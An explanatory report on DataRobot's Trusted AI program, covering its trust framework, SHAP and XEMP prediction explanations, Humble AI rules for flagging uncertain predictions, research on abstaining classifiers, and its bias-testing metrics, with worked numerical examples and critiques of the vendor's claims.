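# DataRobot's Trusted AI program: Humble AI, fairness testing and model explanations

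## What DataRobot means by trusted AI, and how it explains a prediction

DataRobot is an American software company that sells tools for building, deploying and monitoring machine-learning models. Two former colleagues at Travelers Insurance founded it in 2012, according to a company profile, AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI development, operations, and governance*. Its older line of business is automated machine learning (AutoML), which tries many kinds of model on a dataset and ranks the results. A hospital, for instance, might upload a table with one row per past patient. One column records whether the patient was readmitted soon after going home, and the other columns, called features, hold things like age, weight and number of medications. The software trains a range of models to predict readmission from the features, tests them on rows it kept out of training, and ranks them on a leaderboard.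 The hospital picks one and deploys it, which means connecting it to new patients' data so that it returns a prediction for each.

In 2020 DataRobot named healthcare, banking and insurance among its customers' industries. In its June 2026 press release, *A 3X Leader for the Agentic Era*, it said it had "hundreds of organizations worldwide" as customers and called itself "the agentic workforce platform". DataRobot still offers predictive models but now emphasizes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, and the Agent Workforce Platform it launched with the chipmaker NVIDIA (DataRobot, 2025). In a September 2026 analyst's note, *Inside DataRobot's Enterprise Agentic Strategy*, Nick Patience points to deployments at Chevron and Aon and to survey data suggesting that adoption has room to grow.

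DataRobot now uses the "Trusted AI" label less. It described itself as "delivering trusted AI technology" in the standard paragraph at the end of a June 2020 press release. No such phrase appears in the 2026 version of that paragraph or on the DataRobot homepage. None of the press releases from June to November 2026 in DataRobot's *Newsroom* has the label in its title, though "governance" and "control" appear. The 2026 documentation still includes the tools.

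While the label was in use, it had a team behind it, which DataRobot (2020) described in August 2020 as more than 40 engineers, data scientists and developers under a vice president of AI Trust. On June 17 of that year, DataRobot (2020) announced several features, including Humble AI, which lets customers set rules for predictions that look uncertain. It added automatic bias testing on December 15. Tools that change a model to reduce its bias seem to have come later, since DataRobot's *How to Build and Govern Trusted AI Systems* (2021), from the end of November 2021, covers testing, diagnosis and monitoring but mentions no way to correct bias.

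### Trust as a relationship

DataRobot's *Trusted AI 101*, a guide for people who build or use AI systems, defines trust as "a characteristic of the human-machine relationship". On this definition, trust forms between a particular person and a particular system, so a vendor cannot build it into the product as it can accuracy. The department that commissioned a banking app and the customer who uses it at home may need different evidence before they rely on it. DataRobot calls such evidence "trust signals" and compares them to the things people look for in each other, such as eye contact in a business partner or a diploma on a doctor's wall. For an AI system, the signals are metrics, charts, certifications and tools.

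The guide sorts trust into three categories and thirteen dimensions.

| Category | What it concerns | Dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | How well the model predicts | Data quality; accuracy; robustness and stability; speed |
| Operations | How reliable the surrounding system is | Compliance; security; humility; governance and monitoring; business rules |
| Ethics | Whether the model fits the user's values, and its effect on the world | Privacy; bias and fairness; explainability and transparency; impact |

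DataRobot groups humility under operations, and fairness and explainability under ethics. The placement of humility is a little surprising, since it concerns how sure a model is of its predictions. The reason is probably that DataRobot also considers how the system should respond to uncertainty, which is a matter for the software and staff around the model.

The definition has a gap, because people often trust things that do not deserve it. DataRobot partly closes this gap by adding that signals let users prove to themselves that a system is trustworthy. But trustworthiness is a property of the system, so a signal is useful only if it reflects how trustworthy the system is, and some signals may do this much better than others.

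DataRobot also says the dimensions are "not a checklist". That is defensible, since a hospital and a streaming service need different things, but it leaves unclear what would count as failing one. DataRobot presents most of the dimensions as questions (how do you keep your data secure? who monitors the model over time?) without saying which answers would be acceptable. An earlier DataRobot post, *AI You Can Trust* (2020), comes closer to naming failures. It lists unexplainable "black box" algorithms in high-stakes decisions, training data that lack diversity, biased models, and target leakage, where a model learns from information it won't have when making real predictions. Older DataRobot documentation, in a copy on Hugging Face, illustrates leakage with a scheme for predicting Super Bowl winners from the next day's newspapers.

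Leakage is close to a yes-or-no matter. A model can also fail a bias test, but only after someone has chosen a metric and a cut-off. DataRobot offers no equivalent test for explainability, so a customer could claim to have met that dimension simply by switching on the explanation tools. How much that claim means depends a good deal on what those tools compute.

### Which features matter to a model

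Feature Impact ranks features by how much each matters to the model overall. DataRobot's *Feature Impact* page describes the default method, permutation. The software takes a sample of training rows (2,500 by default, 100,000 at most) and measures the model's accuracy on them. Then it shuffles one column, so that each patient gets another patient's age but the rest of the row stays the same, and measures accuracy again. The drop in accuracy is that feature's impact. The software repeats this for every feature and rescales the results so that the top feature gets 100%. Suppose a model predicts correctly for 80% of patients, but for only 70% after shuffling the number of diagnoses and 78% after shuffling age. The drops are 10 points and 2 points, so diagnoses score 100% and age scores 20%.

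Users can also choose a version based on SHAP, a method for explaining single predictions that is described below. It averages the absolute size of a feature's SHAP values over a sample, 5,000 rows by default. The two rankings can differ because permutation measures lost accuracy, while the SHAP version measures how far a feature moves the predictions, whether or not they become more accurate. A feature that moves predictions a lot, but worsens them about as often as it improves them, could rank high on SHAP and score near zero on permutation.

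Correlated features, such as diagnoses and medications, which tend to rise together, complicate both. DataRobot warns that linear models with an L1 penalty, which drives weak coefficients to zero, will concentrate the impact on one such feature, while tree-based models spread it over all of them. So the same information can look like one important feature or several middling ones, depending on the algorithm, and a low rank is weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

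Feature Effects shows how a model's predictions change with a feature's value, whereas Feature Impact shows only how much the feature matters. To plot partial dependence for the number of diagnoses, for example, Feature Effects takes up to 1,000 rows, sets the number to one in all of them and averages the model's predictions, then repeats this with two, three and so on. In the readmission data in DataRobot's *Feature Effects*, patients with two diagnoses had roughly a 23% chance of readmission, against an average prediction of 25%. Among the 201 patients with seven diagnoses, the actual rate was 43.2% and the partial dependence was 40.7%. The actual rate describes people who really had seven diagnoses and who probably differed from other patients in many other ways, while the partial dependence is the model's average prediction if everyone in the sample had seven.

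### Explaining a single prediction

DataRobot's Prediction Explanations list the features that pushed a particular prediction up or down. A doctor, for example, could use them to see what affected one patient's score. DataRobot has used two methods to generate these explanations.

XEMP (eXemplar-based Explanations of Model Predictions) is DataRobot's own explanation method. It varies one feature at a time to find the values that most changed the prediction compared with an average row of data. In an example from DataRobot's *XEMP Prediction Explanations*, a model gives a patient an 89.4% probability of readmission, and the features that strongly raise this probability include the patient's weight, three emergency visits and 25 medications. A feature can also push a prediction in the opposite direction from the overall result. In DataRobot's hypothetical example, a 107-year-old woman with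 a broken hip has a very high risk, but her excellent blood pressure gets a negative mark because the risk would be higher with a different reading.

The marks run from three plus signs to three minus signs. They are easy to misread because they rank features within one patient's row and can't be used to compare patients. For models with ten or more features, DataRobot's *XEMP qualitative strength* describes a calculation that divides each feature's raw strength by the sum of the ten largest absolute strengths in the same row. A result above 0.2 gets three plus signs. If a patient's weight has a strength of 0.12 and the ten largest add up to 0.5, the result is 0.24, which gets +++. If another patient's weight has a strength of 0.012 and the ten largest add up to 0.05, the result is also 0.24 and gets the same mark, although the effect is a tenth as large.

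DataRobot has largely moved on from XEMP. The older interface, DataRobot Classic, offered a choice of methods, but DataRobot's *Individual Prediction Explanations (XEMP)* now limits XEMP to anomaly detection, clustering and multiclass models (those with more than two categories). Everything else uses SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). DataRobot said it made the change because SHAP's open-source code is transparent. It also says SHAP is 5 to 20 times as fast. The transparency argument is fair, since outsiders can inspect SHAP's code but have only the company's description of XEMP.

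SHAP uses a method from game theory. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payout among team members who had contributed different amounts. Each member receives a weighted average of what they add on joining every possible subteam. SHAP treats the features as the team members and the gap between the prediction being explained and the average prediction as the payout.

DataRobot's *Prediction Explanations overview* gives a credit example in which the average default rate is 5%, but the model predicts 50% for an unemployed applicant with ten credit cards. SHAP attributes 25 percentage points of the 45-point difference to the cards and 20 to unemployment. DataRobot omits the intermediate steps, but it is easy to supply figures that produce this result.

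| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Average prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 5% |
| Ten credit cards only | 20% |
| Unemployment only | 15% |
| Both | 50% |

Adding the cards first raises the prediction from 5% to 20%, a gain of 15 points. Adding them after unemployment raises it from 15% to 50%, a gain of 35, so their average gain is 25. Unemployment adds 10 points when it comes first (from 5% to 15%) and 30 when it comes second (from 20% to 50%), for an average of 20. The two average gains add up to 45 points, the difference between the average prediction of 5% and this applicant's score of 50%.

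If the middle rows were 30% and 25% instead, the cards would add 25 points and unemployment 20 in either order, and the explanation would be the same. In this version, the two effects add up. In the first, the two features together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits that surplus evenly between them. Someone who sees only "25 and 20" cannot tell which model produced it.

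The software has to consider every subset of the features, and each added feature doubles the number of subsets. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, except for some kinds of model. According to DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, the software uses a fast exact algorithm for tree-based models, an approximation for neural networks, and a general-purpose method for models without a specialised one.

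The same reference page has a warning about the units of SHAP values. Many yes-or-no models work internally in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and convert to a probability only at the end. For these models, the specialised algorithms return SHAP values in log-odds. The credit applicant's values would then add up to about 2.94, the distance between 5% and 50% on that scale, instead of 45 percentage points, and a user who read them as percentages would badly misinterpret them.

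### What an explanation leaves open

DataRobot also cautions that "the calculations do not fully explain how a prediction is computed". Recent research finds cases where SHAP is misleading about the model itself.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) works through a model small enough to check by hand, with two features that are each 0 or 1.

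| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Model's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, feature 1 equals 1. The output is 1 whenever that is so, which means feature 1 alone determines the output and feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output over all four rows is 0.75. Fixing feature 1 first raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Fixing feature 2 first raises it to 1.25, and then fixing feature 1 lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and the loss cancel, so feature 1 gets a SHAP value of zero, while feature 2 gets 0.25.

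A defender of SHAP can reply that its arithmetic is right and that it was meant to divide up a prediction's distance from an average, not to find the feature that guarantees the output. That seems correct, and a constructed example cannot show how often the problem arises in commercial data. Still, a loan officer who saw a zero next to feature 1 would conclude that it played no part. Létoffé and colleagues trace the problem to the averages that SHAP feeds into Shapley's formula. They keep the formula and propose replacing the averages with a substitute based on logic.

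XEMP, as DataRobot describes it, might do better here, since changing feature 1 alone changes the output and changing feature 2 alone does not. But methods that vary one feature at a time can also mislead. If a lender's model refuses anyone who is unemployed or bankrupt, and an applicant is both, changing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, so neither appears to matter.

Correlated features also make single predictions harder to explain. To estimate what a model would predict without a given feature, SHAP commonly fills in values from elsewhere in the data as if the features were independent. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests explanation methods on a simplified model of atmospheric convection, warns that this can create combinations that never occur, and so potentially misleading explanations. In hospital data, the equivalent might be a 20-year-old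 with the prescriptions of an 80-year-old. The model was not trained on such patients, but its predictions for them affect the explanation for a real one. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), also lists sensitivity to correlated features among the known weaknesses of Shapley-based methods.

The fill-in values also come from a sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a different sample can produce a different explanation of the same prediction by the same model. DataRobot states that, outside time-series work, a row's SHAP values depend only on the values in that row. Holding the sample fixed would make the results repeatable, even if that sample were a poor choice.

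An explanation can describe the model perfectly without showing what causes the outcome being predicted. DataRobot's documentation blurs this distinction in a story about Sam, a business analyst at a manufacturer, who gathers explanations of predicted product failures so that her team can "address the causes of failure". If the plant skips maintenance on its oldest machines, and those machines also run hot, a model may rely heavily on temperature. Cooling the machines would then lower the predicted failure rate but might not lower the actual one. The explanations give Sam a useful list of things to investigate, but she would need an experiment, or at least some knowledge of the machinery, to establish a cause.

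An explanation also does not show that the prediction is right. DataRobot recommends explanations as a way to check whether a prediction "makes sense", and they can expose a model that relies on something absurd, but a wrong prediction can still have a sensible-looking explanation. SHAP values add up to the model's output whatever that output is, and the calculation does not take into account what later happened to the person. The credit applicant's 50% would break down into 25 and 20 whether the model had been trained on thousands of similar people or none.

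## Humble AI: rules for uncertain predictions

Humble AI is meant to catch predictions that deserve less trust. The owner of a deployed model (a "deployment", in DataRobot's terms) writes humility rules. Each rule pairs a trigger, a condition the software checks on every prediction, with an action to take if the condition is met.

DataRobot already had drift monitoring, which compares incoming data with the model's training data. It might show a lender that this month's applicants earn less than earlier ones. But drift shows up only across many predictions. If a clerk types an extra zero into one applicant's income, the averages barely move and the model scores the applicant anyway. In its launch post, DataRobot (2020) argued that monitoring "at an aggregated level" was not enough, and that customers also needed a way to act on an individual prediction as it occurred.

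### Triggers and actions

The current documentation, DataRobot's *Set up humility rules*, lists three triggers, one of which works differently for two kinds of model.

| Trigger | What it checks | When it fires | Source of calculated thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain prediction (regression) | The predicted number | Outside the range | Holdout |
| Uncertain prediction (binary classification) | The predicted probability | Inside the band | Holdout |
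| Outlying input | One numeric feature | Outside the range | Training data |
| Low observation region | One categorical feature | Value not on the owner's list | None; the owner writes the list |

The uncertain prediction trigger is easy to get backwards because it works in opposite ways for regression and binary classification. A regression model predicts a number, such as the cost of an insurance claim, and the trigger fires when that number is unusually low or high. A binary classification model gives the probability of one of two outcomes, and the trigger fires when that probability falls within a band, usually somewhere around the middle. A regression prediction can therefore be unreliable without firing the trigger. For example, a predicted claim of $9,000 could be well within the normal range even if the model's predictions for such claims were often wrong by $8,000.

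DataRobot's own documentation has made this mistake. The version 11.1 edition of *Set up humility rules* gives a regression example with two rules, one with a range of 1 to 55 and the other 45 to 60, and says a prediction of 50 triggers both. Because 50 is inside both ranges, it should trigger neither. DataRobot's descriptions of the low observation trigger also conflict. In the launch post, the owner lists unwelcome values, but by November 2020, in *Delivering Trusted AI with Humility Rules* (2020), the list holds acceptable values, as it does today. Someone who followed the launch post with the current software would flag nearly every ordinary row.

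Owners can type in thresholds or, for models built in DataRobot, click a button to calculate them. The software calculates prediction thresholds from the holdout, the rows kept out of training. This is sensible because models tend to make more confident predictions on rows they were trained on. It calculates input thresholds from the training data because they are meant to catch values absent from that data. The documentation does not give the formula for either.

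When a rule fires, it takes one of three actions. "No operation" leaves the prediction unchanged and records that the rule fired. "Override prediction" replaces the prediction with a value the owner chose in advance, such as one of the two class labels or, for regression, the mean. "Throw error" returns an error.

Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone at 0.5 or above. The lender adds an uncertain prediction rule that covers probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. Applicants at 0.15 and 0.91 don't trigger the rule, so the first gets the loan and the second is refused as usual. An applicant at 0.52 does trigger it. If the rule's action is "no operation", the lender's system still receives a prediction of default, but with a flag. If the action is to return an error, the system receives no usable prediction and the lender has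 to decide some other way.

With an override, everyone in the band, including the third applicant, gets the label the lender chose beforehand. If that label is "will default", the lender refuses everyone from 0.4 upward. If it is "will not default", the lender approves everyone up to 0.6. Either way, moving the cutoff would have the same effect. An override makes more sense with the input triggers, where it can replace a prediction based on an income that is obviously a typing error.

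DataRobot recommends two rules, one for uncertain predictions and one for outlying values of the numeric feature that ranks highest on Feature Impact. Both use no operation, so a customer who only accepts these recommendations has a record of doubtful predictions, but every prediction goes out unchanged. This is a reasonable way to start. DataRobot suggests using no operation to find out whether a rule fires too often or too rarely, and a summary page charts the counts over time.

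### When rules conflict, and other limits

Several rules can fire on the same prediction. The software then applies the first one in the owner's list that changes the value, unless any of the triggered rules throws an error, in which case the error wins. In the documentation's example, a regression model predicts 100. Rule 1 has a range of 1 to 50 and overrides the prediction to 55. Rule 2 has a range of 45 to 50 and overrides it to 66. Both fire, and the result is 55 because Rule 1 comes first. If Rule 2 throws an error instead, the customer gets the error, even though Rule 2 is lower in the list. (The replacement value of 55 is itself outside both ranges, so an override is not necessarily a value that the rules would accept.)

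The new-series rule applies to models that forecast many series at once, such as the sales of every product in a shop. It fires when a series was absent from the training data and has too little history for an accurate forecast, as with a product that has just gone on sale. The owner can leave the forecast unchanged, return an error, substitute a fixed number, or use the average across all series (for yes-or-no forecasts, the most frequent class). The owner can also hand the forecast to a second model built for new series, which is perhaps the best idea in the feature because that model is better equipped for these hard cases. But the software disables the rule if the owner later replaces the deployed model with one from a different project.

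A deployment can have at most ten humility rules, and only its owners can write or edit them. In the version 11.1 documentation, time series deployments can have only one rule. The uncertain prediction trigger does not work for multiclass models. The documentation lists "Override prediction" as the only trigger for those models, but override is an action, so it is unclear what they do support.

### How humble the rules are

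Under Humble AI's rules, the model produces a number, and separate software compares it with a threshold. Neither step estimates which inputs the model can predict reliably. DataRobot therefore overstates what the rules do when it says they enable models "to recognize, in real time, when they make uncertain predictions".

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome: among a thousand very similar borrowers, half may default, and no model could predict which half. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model has learned. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a probability near 0.5 is a fair sign of aleatoric uncertainty, but checking for one can miss epistemic uncertainty entirely. For example, a lender that has only served salaried employees might start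 taking applications from freelancers. The model could give a freelancer a 4% chance of default because the features it relies on happen to look good, and 4% is far below the band that marks a prediction as uncertain.

The two input triggers are a rough check for unfamiliar data, and they might help here if the lender had listed the employment types it knew. But each rule covers only one feature. A 22-year-old applicant with 30 years at the same employer would pass separate rules on age and length of service, because each value is normal on its own. The limit of ten rules also means that a model with fifty features will have at least forty that no rule covers.

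The rules still have real advantages. They are easy to read, take very little computation, and work on models that DataRobot did not build. A compliance officer who has never heard of epistemic uncertainty can understand "flag any income above $400,000" and argue about whether $400,000 is the right figure. According to a tip on DataRobot's community site, data scientists and software engineers often miscommunicate about odd cases, and a written rule forces them to agree on what should happen. Even a crude check that catches a typing error is much better than none. These advantages support calling the feature a set of guardrails, as DataRobot also does, but they give little reason to call it "humble".

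No one appears to have published an independent test of the rules, so there are no outside figures on what share of a model's errors they catch or how many good predictions they flag.

### Who reviews the uncertain cases

In a 2021 interview with VentureBeat, Ted Kwartler, then DataRobot's vice president of Trusted AI, described humble AI as a space between two outcomes where the customer can apply caveats, "so a human has to go review it". Other company material gives the same impression. Khatry's *Humility in AI* (2020) describes humility as a way to add human expertise where a model is weak. DataRobot's *The Feedback Loop* (2020) argues that people should be able to intervene in a single prediction, and lists the same three actions as the documentation. An undated sign-up page for a Data Science Central podcast with a DataRobot speaker goes further and mentions "alerting an administrator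 for human review".

Each of the three actions returns a signal to the customer, and none sends the case to a person. DataRobot's *Make predictions with the API* shows what these signals look like. When a rule fires with the "no operation" action, the response contains the usual prediction plus a "humility" entry with the rule's name, its ID and the value "true". The error action returns code 480 and a short message. For an override, the sample response gives 5220 as the prediction and keeps the model's original output, about 122.8, in a separate field.

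To get the review that Kwartler describes, the lender would have to write software that reads the humility entry, holds back the automatic decision, puts the application in someone's queue, and records what that person decides. It would also need enough staff to work through the queue. None of this is especially difficult, but it is most of the work of setting up a review, and if the lender skipped it, nobody would read the flag. With the override, a program that reads only the main prediction field would mistake 5220 for the model's own prediction.

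### Classifiers that abstain

The idea that a classifier can withhold a prediction is much older than DataRobot. C. K. Chow described it in papers from 1957 and 1970, and researchers now call it the reject option or selective classification. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) summarizes Chow's rule as predicting the most probable class only when confidence is high enough, given the penalties for errors and rejections, and otherwise rejecting.

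The rule gives one way to choose a band. Suppose a wrong decision costs the lender $500 in either direction, and a review costs $200 and always reaches the right answer. Refusing the applicant at 0.52 has a 48% chance of being wrong, for an expected cost of $240, so a review is cheaper. Approving the applicant at 0.15 has an expected cost of $75, so a review isn't worth it. A review and an automatic decision cost the same at 0.4 and 0.6, which are the limits of the band in the example.

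However, a lender's two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. If a default costs $1,000, turning away a good customer costs $250 and a review costs $100, the band should run from 0.1 to 0.6. The applicant at 0.15 now needs a review, and a band centered on 0.5 would have missed them. DataRobot's software allows a lopsided band like this, but the owner has to work out that they need one.

Researchers judge such systems by coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and by risk, the error rate among those answers. Say the lender's model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants. 100 applicants fall in the band, and the model is wrong about 46 of them. Coverage is 90%, and risk falls from 10% to 6%, because 54 errors remain among 900 answers. A perfect selector would have withheld only the 100 wrong predictions, leaving no errors.

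In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trace this shortfall, which is 6 percentage points here, to unpredictable randomness, the model's limited capacity and poor ranking, where some errors get higher confidence scores than some correct predictions. Changes in the data after training can add to it. They find that the usual ways of recalibrating a model's probabilities do little to close the gap, because they rescale the scores but mostly keep their order. DataRobot's adjustable thresholds have a similar limit. Widening a band catches more errors, but it also flags more correct predictions, and it won't flag the freelancer at 4% until it covers almost everyone.

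Some cases also call for abstaining for reasons that have little to do with confidence. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a paper on automated job interviews, points out that a candidate's partial account of their work may support neither a favorable nor an unfavorable judgment. A model could still produce a confident score from that account.

### Uneven effects on groups

Abstaining can also make a model less fair. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five image and text datasets. The models abstained when their confidence fell below a threshold, which for two classes means when the predicted probability fell within a band centered on 0.5. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models answered fewer cases, but the least accurate groups gained much less. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge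 how one sentence relates to another, reducing the share of cases answered from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a set of photographs in which the model predicts hair color, the worst group's accuracy fell.

This happened because the worst-performing groups had unusually many confident errors. A threshold removes low-confidence predictions, so if a group's errors are mostly confident ones, the remaining predictions can be less accurate than the full set. Jones and colleagues found that abstaining helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups, but this requires knowing people's groups during training.

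A second problem is that a model that declines uncertain cases may answer less often for some groups than for others. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) set thresholds so that three image models would answer about 80% of cases, then measured how far the answer rate for the least-answered group fell below the overall rate. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, the gaps were 13.3, 22.0 and 15.6 points. On NICO++, which shows objects in six kinds of setting, they were 6.1 to 9.6 points. A different confidence score cut the Waterbirds gaps to between 4.0 and 6.2 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, it raised error by about 4 points and did not reliably narrow the gap.

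The effect is not inevitable. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports on models that predict students' performance and abstain on about a fifth of cases. Abstention rates ranged from 19% to 22% across genders, but rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older students face harder mathematics.

These figures come from bird photographs, so they can't predict what a DataRobot customer would see with loan applications, but the same mechanism could apply. Sargeant and colleagues, who consider consumer credit directly, argue that groups with thin or patchy credit records are likely to get more uncertain predictions. If uncertain cases go to a loan officer who can't see the prediction, two equally creditworthy people may face different processes, with one waiting longer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination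 under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They prefer to show the officer the prediction with a warning, which they consider legally safer, though they are unsure whether it leads to better decisions.

Their preferred design is close to DataRobot's "no operation" action with the flag displayed on the officer's screen, while the design they criticize is closer to the error action. Before choosing an action, a lender whose data include age or gender could also check for the problem by running a rule with "no operation" for a month and counting how often it fires for each group. DataRobot's prediction service supports this because it can return selected input columns alongside each prediction.

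### The other "Humble AI"

*Humble AI* is also the title of an unrelated academic proposal by Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues (2023), published in *Communications of the ACM*. It concerns people whom a system wrongly treats as untrustworthy, such as a borrower who was refused a loan but would have repaid it. Knowles, Richards and colleagues had developed the argument in *Humble Machines* (2022). A lender can count what defaults cost it but never finds out which of the people it refused would have repaid. It therefore tends to underestimate wrongful refusals, and the people wrongly refused have good reason to distrust the system.

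The proposal is to combine skepticism about the model's predictions, curiosity about people who fall below the cutoff, and a commitment to avoid distrusting trustworthy people, even at some loss of efficiency. Curiosity might mean lending to some applicants the model would reject, to see whether they repay. One suggested form of commitment is a system that reports when a prediction is uncertain and passes the decision to a person, which is close to Kwartler's description.

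The two versions of humility can conflict on overrides. DataRobot suggests replacing a doubtful prediction with a "safe" value that "introduces the least risk". For a lender, the safe value is often a refusal, which makes the applicant bear the consequences of the model's uncertainty, a practice Knowles and colleagues want to end.

In *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025), Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues tested the academic version of humble AI on a hiring platform. Their software hides random parts of a candidate's profile, rescores the profile many times, and uses the spread of scores to estimate how likely the candidate is to hold each rank. This comes closer to measuring the model's uncertainty than a fixed threshold does, but there is no known "true" ranking of real candidates to check it against. In pools of 1,000, most candidates were indistinguishable. The researchers then showed 30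 recruiters, human resources staff and policy makers a prototype that listed high-uncertainty candidates separately. One participant warned that recruiters might attribute the uncertainty to the candidate instead of the model.

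## How DataRobot measures and reduces bias

DataRobot's fairness tests check whether a model treats groups of people differently, for example by recommending men for jobs more often than women. In June 2022, a year and a half after releasing the tests, DataRobot (2022) added bias mitigation, which changes a model to narrow the difference. Both work only on binary classification models, so neither applies to a model that sets salaries or insurance premiums.

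### Setting up a test

According to DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness*, the user makes four choices, before or after training. They first choose up to ten protected features, the columns whose groups the test will compare. These must be categorical, so ages must be converted to age brackets. They then mark the favorable outcome, the one the person being assessed would prefer. This is easy to get backwards in lending, because models there usually predict default, while the favorable outcome is "will not default".

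The user next chooses a fairness metric. A questionnaire called "Help me choose" recommends one after a series of questions, each depending on the previous answer. DataRobot warns that the recommendation is a guide, and that the metric may not be the only suitable one, or even the right one. Finally, the user sets a fairness threshold or keeps the default of 0.8.

The software works out a fairness score for each group, such as the share of its members that the model would hire. It then divides each score by the highest:

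fairness value of a group = the group's fairness score ÷ the highest group's fairness score

If the model would hire 50% of men and 30% of women, men get a fairness value of 1.0 and women get 0.6. The software flags women because 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.8. It also checks whether each group is large enough to judge. In an example from DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness reference*, a dataset with 10,000 men and 100 women gets a warning that there is too little data on women.

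DataRobot's explanations sometimes confuse rates with head counts. DataRobot (2021) chose a metric that compares hiring rates, then explained that if a model hires 10 men and 6 women, women get a score of 0.6. That is true only if equal numbers of men and women applied. If the model hired 10 of 100 men and 6 of 20 women, the rates would be 10% and 30%, and the software would flag the men.

### Eight metrics and one group of applicants

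DataRobot sorts its eight metrics into two families. Fairness by representation measures whether groups get similar predictions, and DataRobot recommends it to users willing to depart from the pattern in their data. Fairness by error measures whether the model is equally accurate for each group, and suits users who accept the recorded outcomes as true.

The reference page illustrates the metrics with a model that predicts which applicants a company hired. The counts appear across several examples but together describe one pool of 100 people.

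| | Hired, model agreed | Hired, model would reject | Rejected, model agreed | Rejected, model would hire | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
| Women | 8 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 30 |

Six of the metrics need only these counts. The first two rows below belong to the representation family and the rest to the error family.

| Metric | What it measures | Men | Women | Lower fairness value | Result at 0.8 |
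| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional parity | Share of the group the model would hire | 55/70 = 0.79 | 10/30 = 0.33 | 0.42 (women) | Fails |
| Equal parity | Number the model would hire | 55 | 10 | 0.18 (women) | Fails |
| True favorable rate parity | Share of those hired whom the model would hire | 50/60 = 0.83 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 0.48 (women) | Fails |
| True unfavorable rate parity | Share of those rejected whom the model would reject | 5/10 = 0.50 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.63 (men) | Fails |
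| Favorable predictive value parity | Share of the model's hires whom the company hired | 50/55 = 0.91 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 0.88 (women) | Passes |
| Unfavorable predictive value parity | Share of the model's rejections whom the company rejected | 5/15 = 0.33 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 0.83 (men) | Passes |

The other two metrics, favorable and unfavorable class balance, use the model's probabilities. They compare the average probability for men and women among the people the company hired, and again among those it rejected. DataRobot classifies them as representation metrics, although they depend on actual outcomes.

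The same model therefore passes or fails depending on the metric. A woman the company hired could correctly complain that the model would have rejected 12 of the 20 women hired, but only 10 of the 60 men. The vendor could reply, also correctly, that the model's recommendations are right nearly as often for women as for men.

The true unfavorable rate flags men, even though the model's errors on rejected applicants favor them. The model would wrongly hire half of the men whom the company rejected but only a fifth of the women. DataRobot's formula treats the group with the highest score as the best placed, but on this metric the highest score goes to the group whose rejections the model reproduces most accurately, in this case women. A user who saw only the flag could easily and wrongly conclude that the model disadvantages men.

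The error metrics also treat the company's past decisions as correct. If its managers used to turn down qualified women, a model that copied them would score well on these metrics. Proportional parity doesn't depend on past decisions being correct, but a model can fail it without making any errors. In the example, a model that reproduced every decision would hire 60 of 70 men and 20 of 30 women, which gives women a failing fairness value of 0.78.

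### Why no model can pass everything

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) drew attention to an equation that connects several of these measures. In DataRobot's terms, it gives the share of rejected people whom the model would wrongly hire:

wrongly hired share = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here p is the share of the group that the company hired, v is the favorable predictive value and t is the true favorable rate. The equation gives 6 × 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.5 for men and 2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2 for women, and both results match the counts.

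Suppose an engineer improves the model until women have the same v and t as men. The women's figure becomes 2 × 0.1 × 0.83, or about 0.17, while the men's stays at 0.5. The gap has grown, and the engineer cannot close it while v and t stay equal, because the company hired 86% of men and 67% of women. All three measures can be equal only if the company hired men and women at the same rate or the model makes no errors.

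Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for probabilities. Except in the same two cases, a model cannot satisfy both class balance conditions and also be calibrated in each group. If a model is calibrated in a group, about 70% of the people in that group given a score of 0.7 have the outcome.

These results concern exact equality, but a threshold of 0.8 allows some difference between groups, so a model can pass several tests when the groups' underlying rates are close. When the rates are far apart, the user has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most. DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness as Dimensions of Trusted AI* acknowledges that a model can do well on one metric and badly on another. Because users can set or change the metric after training, they can also keep trying metrics until the model passes one. A company's result would be more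 persuasive if it committed to a metric beforehand and published the results for the others too.

### Where 0.8 comes from

The default threshold comes from American employment law. DataRobot gives the example of an employer that interviews 80% of men and 40% of women, which it says "violates this law". To fix the problem, the employer would have to interview at least 64% of women.

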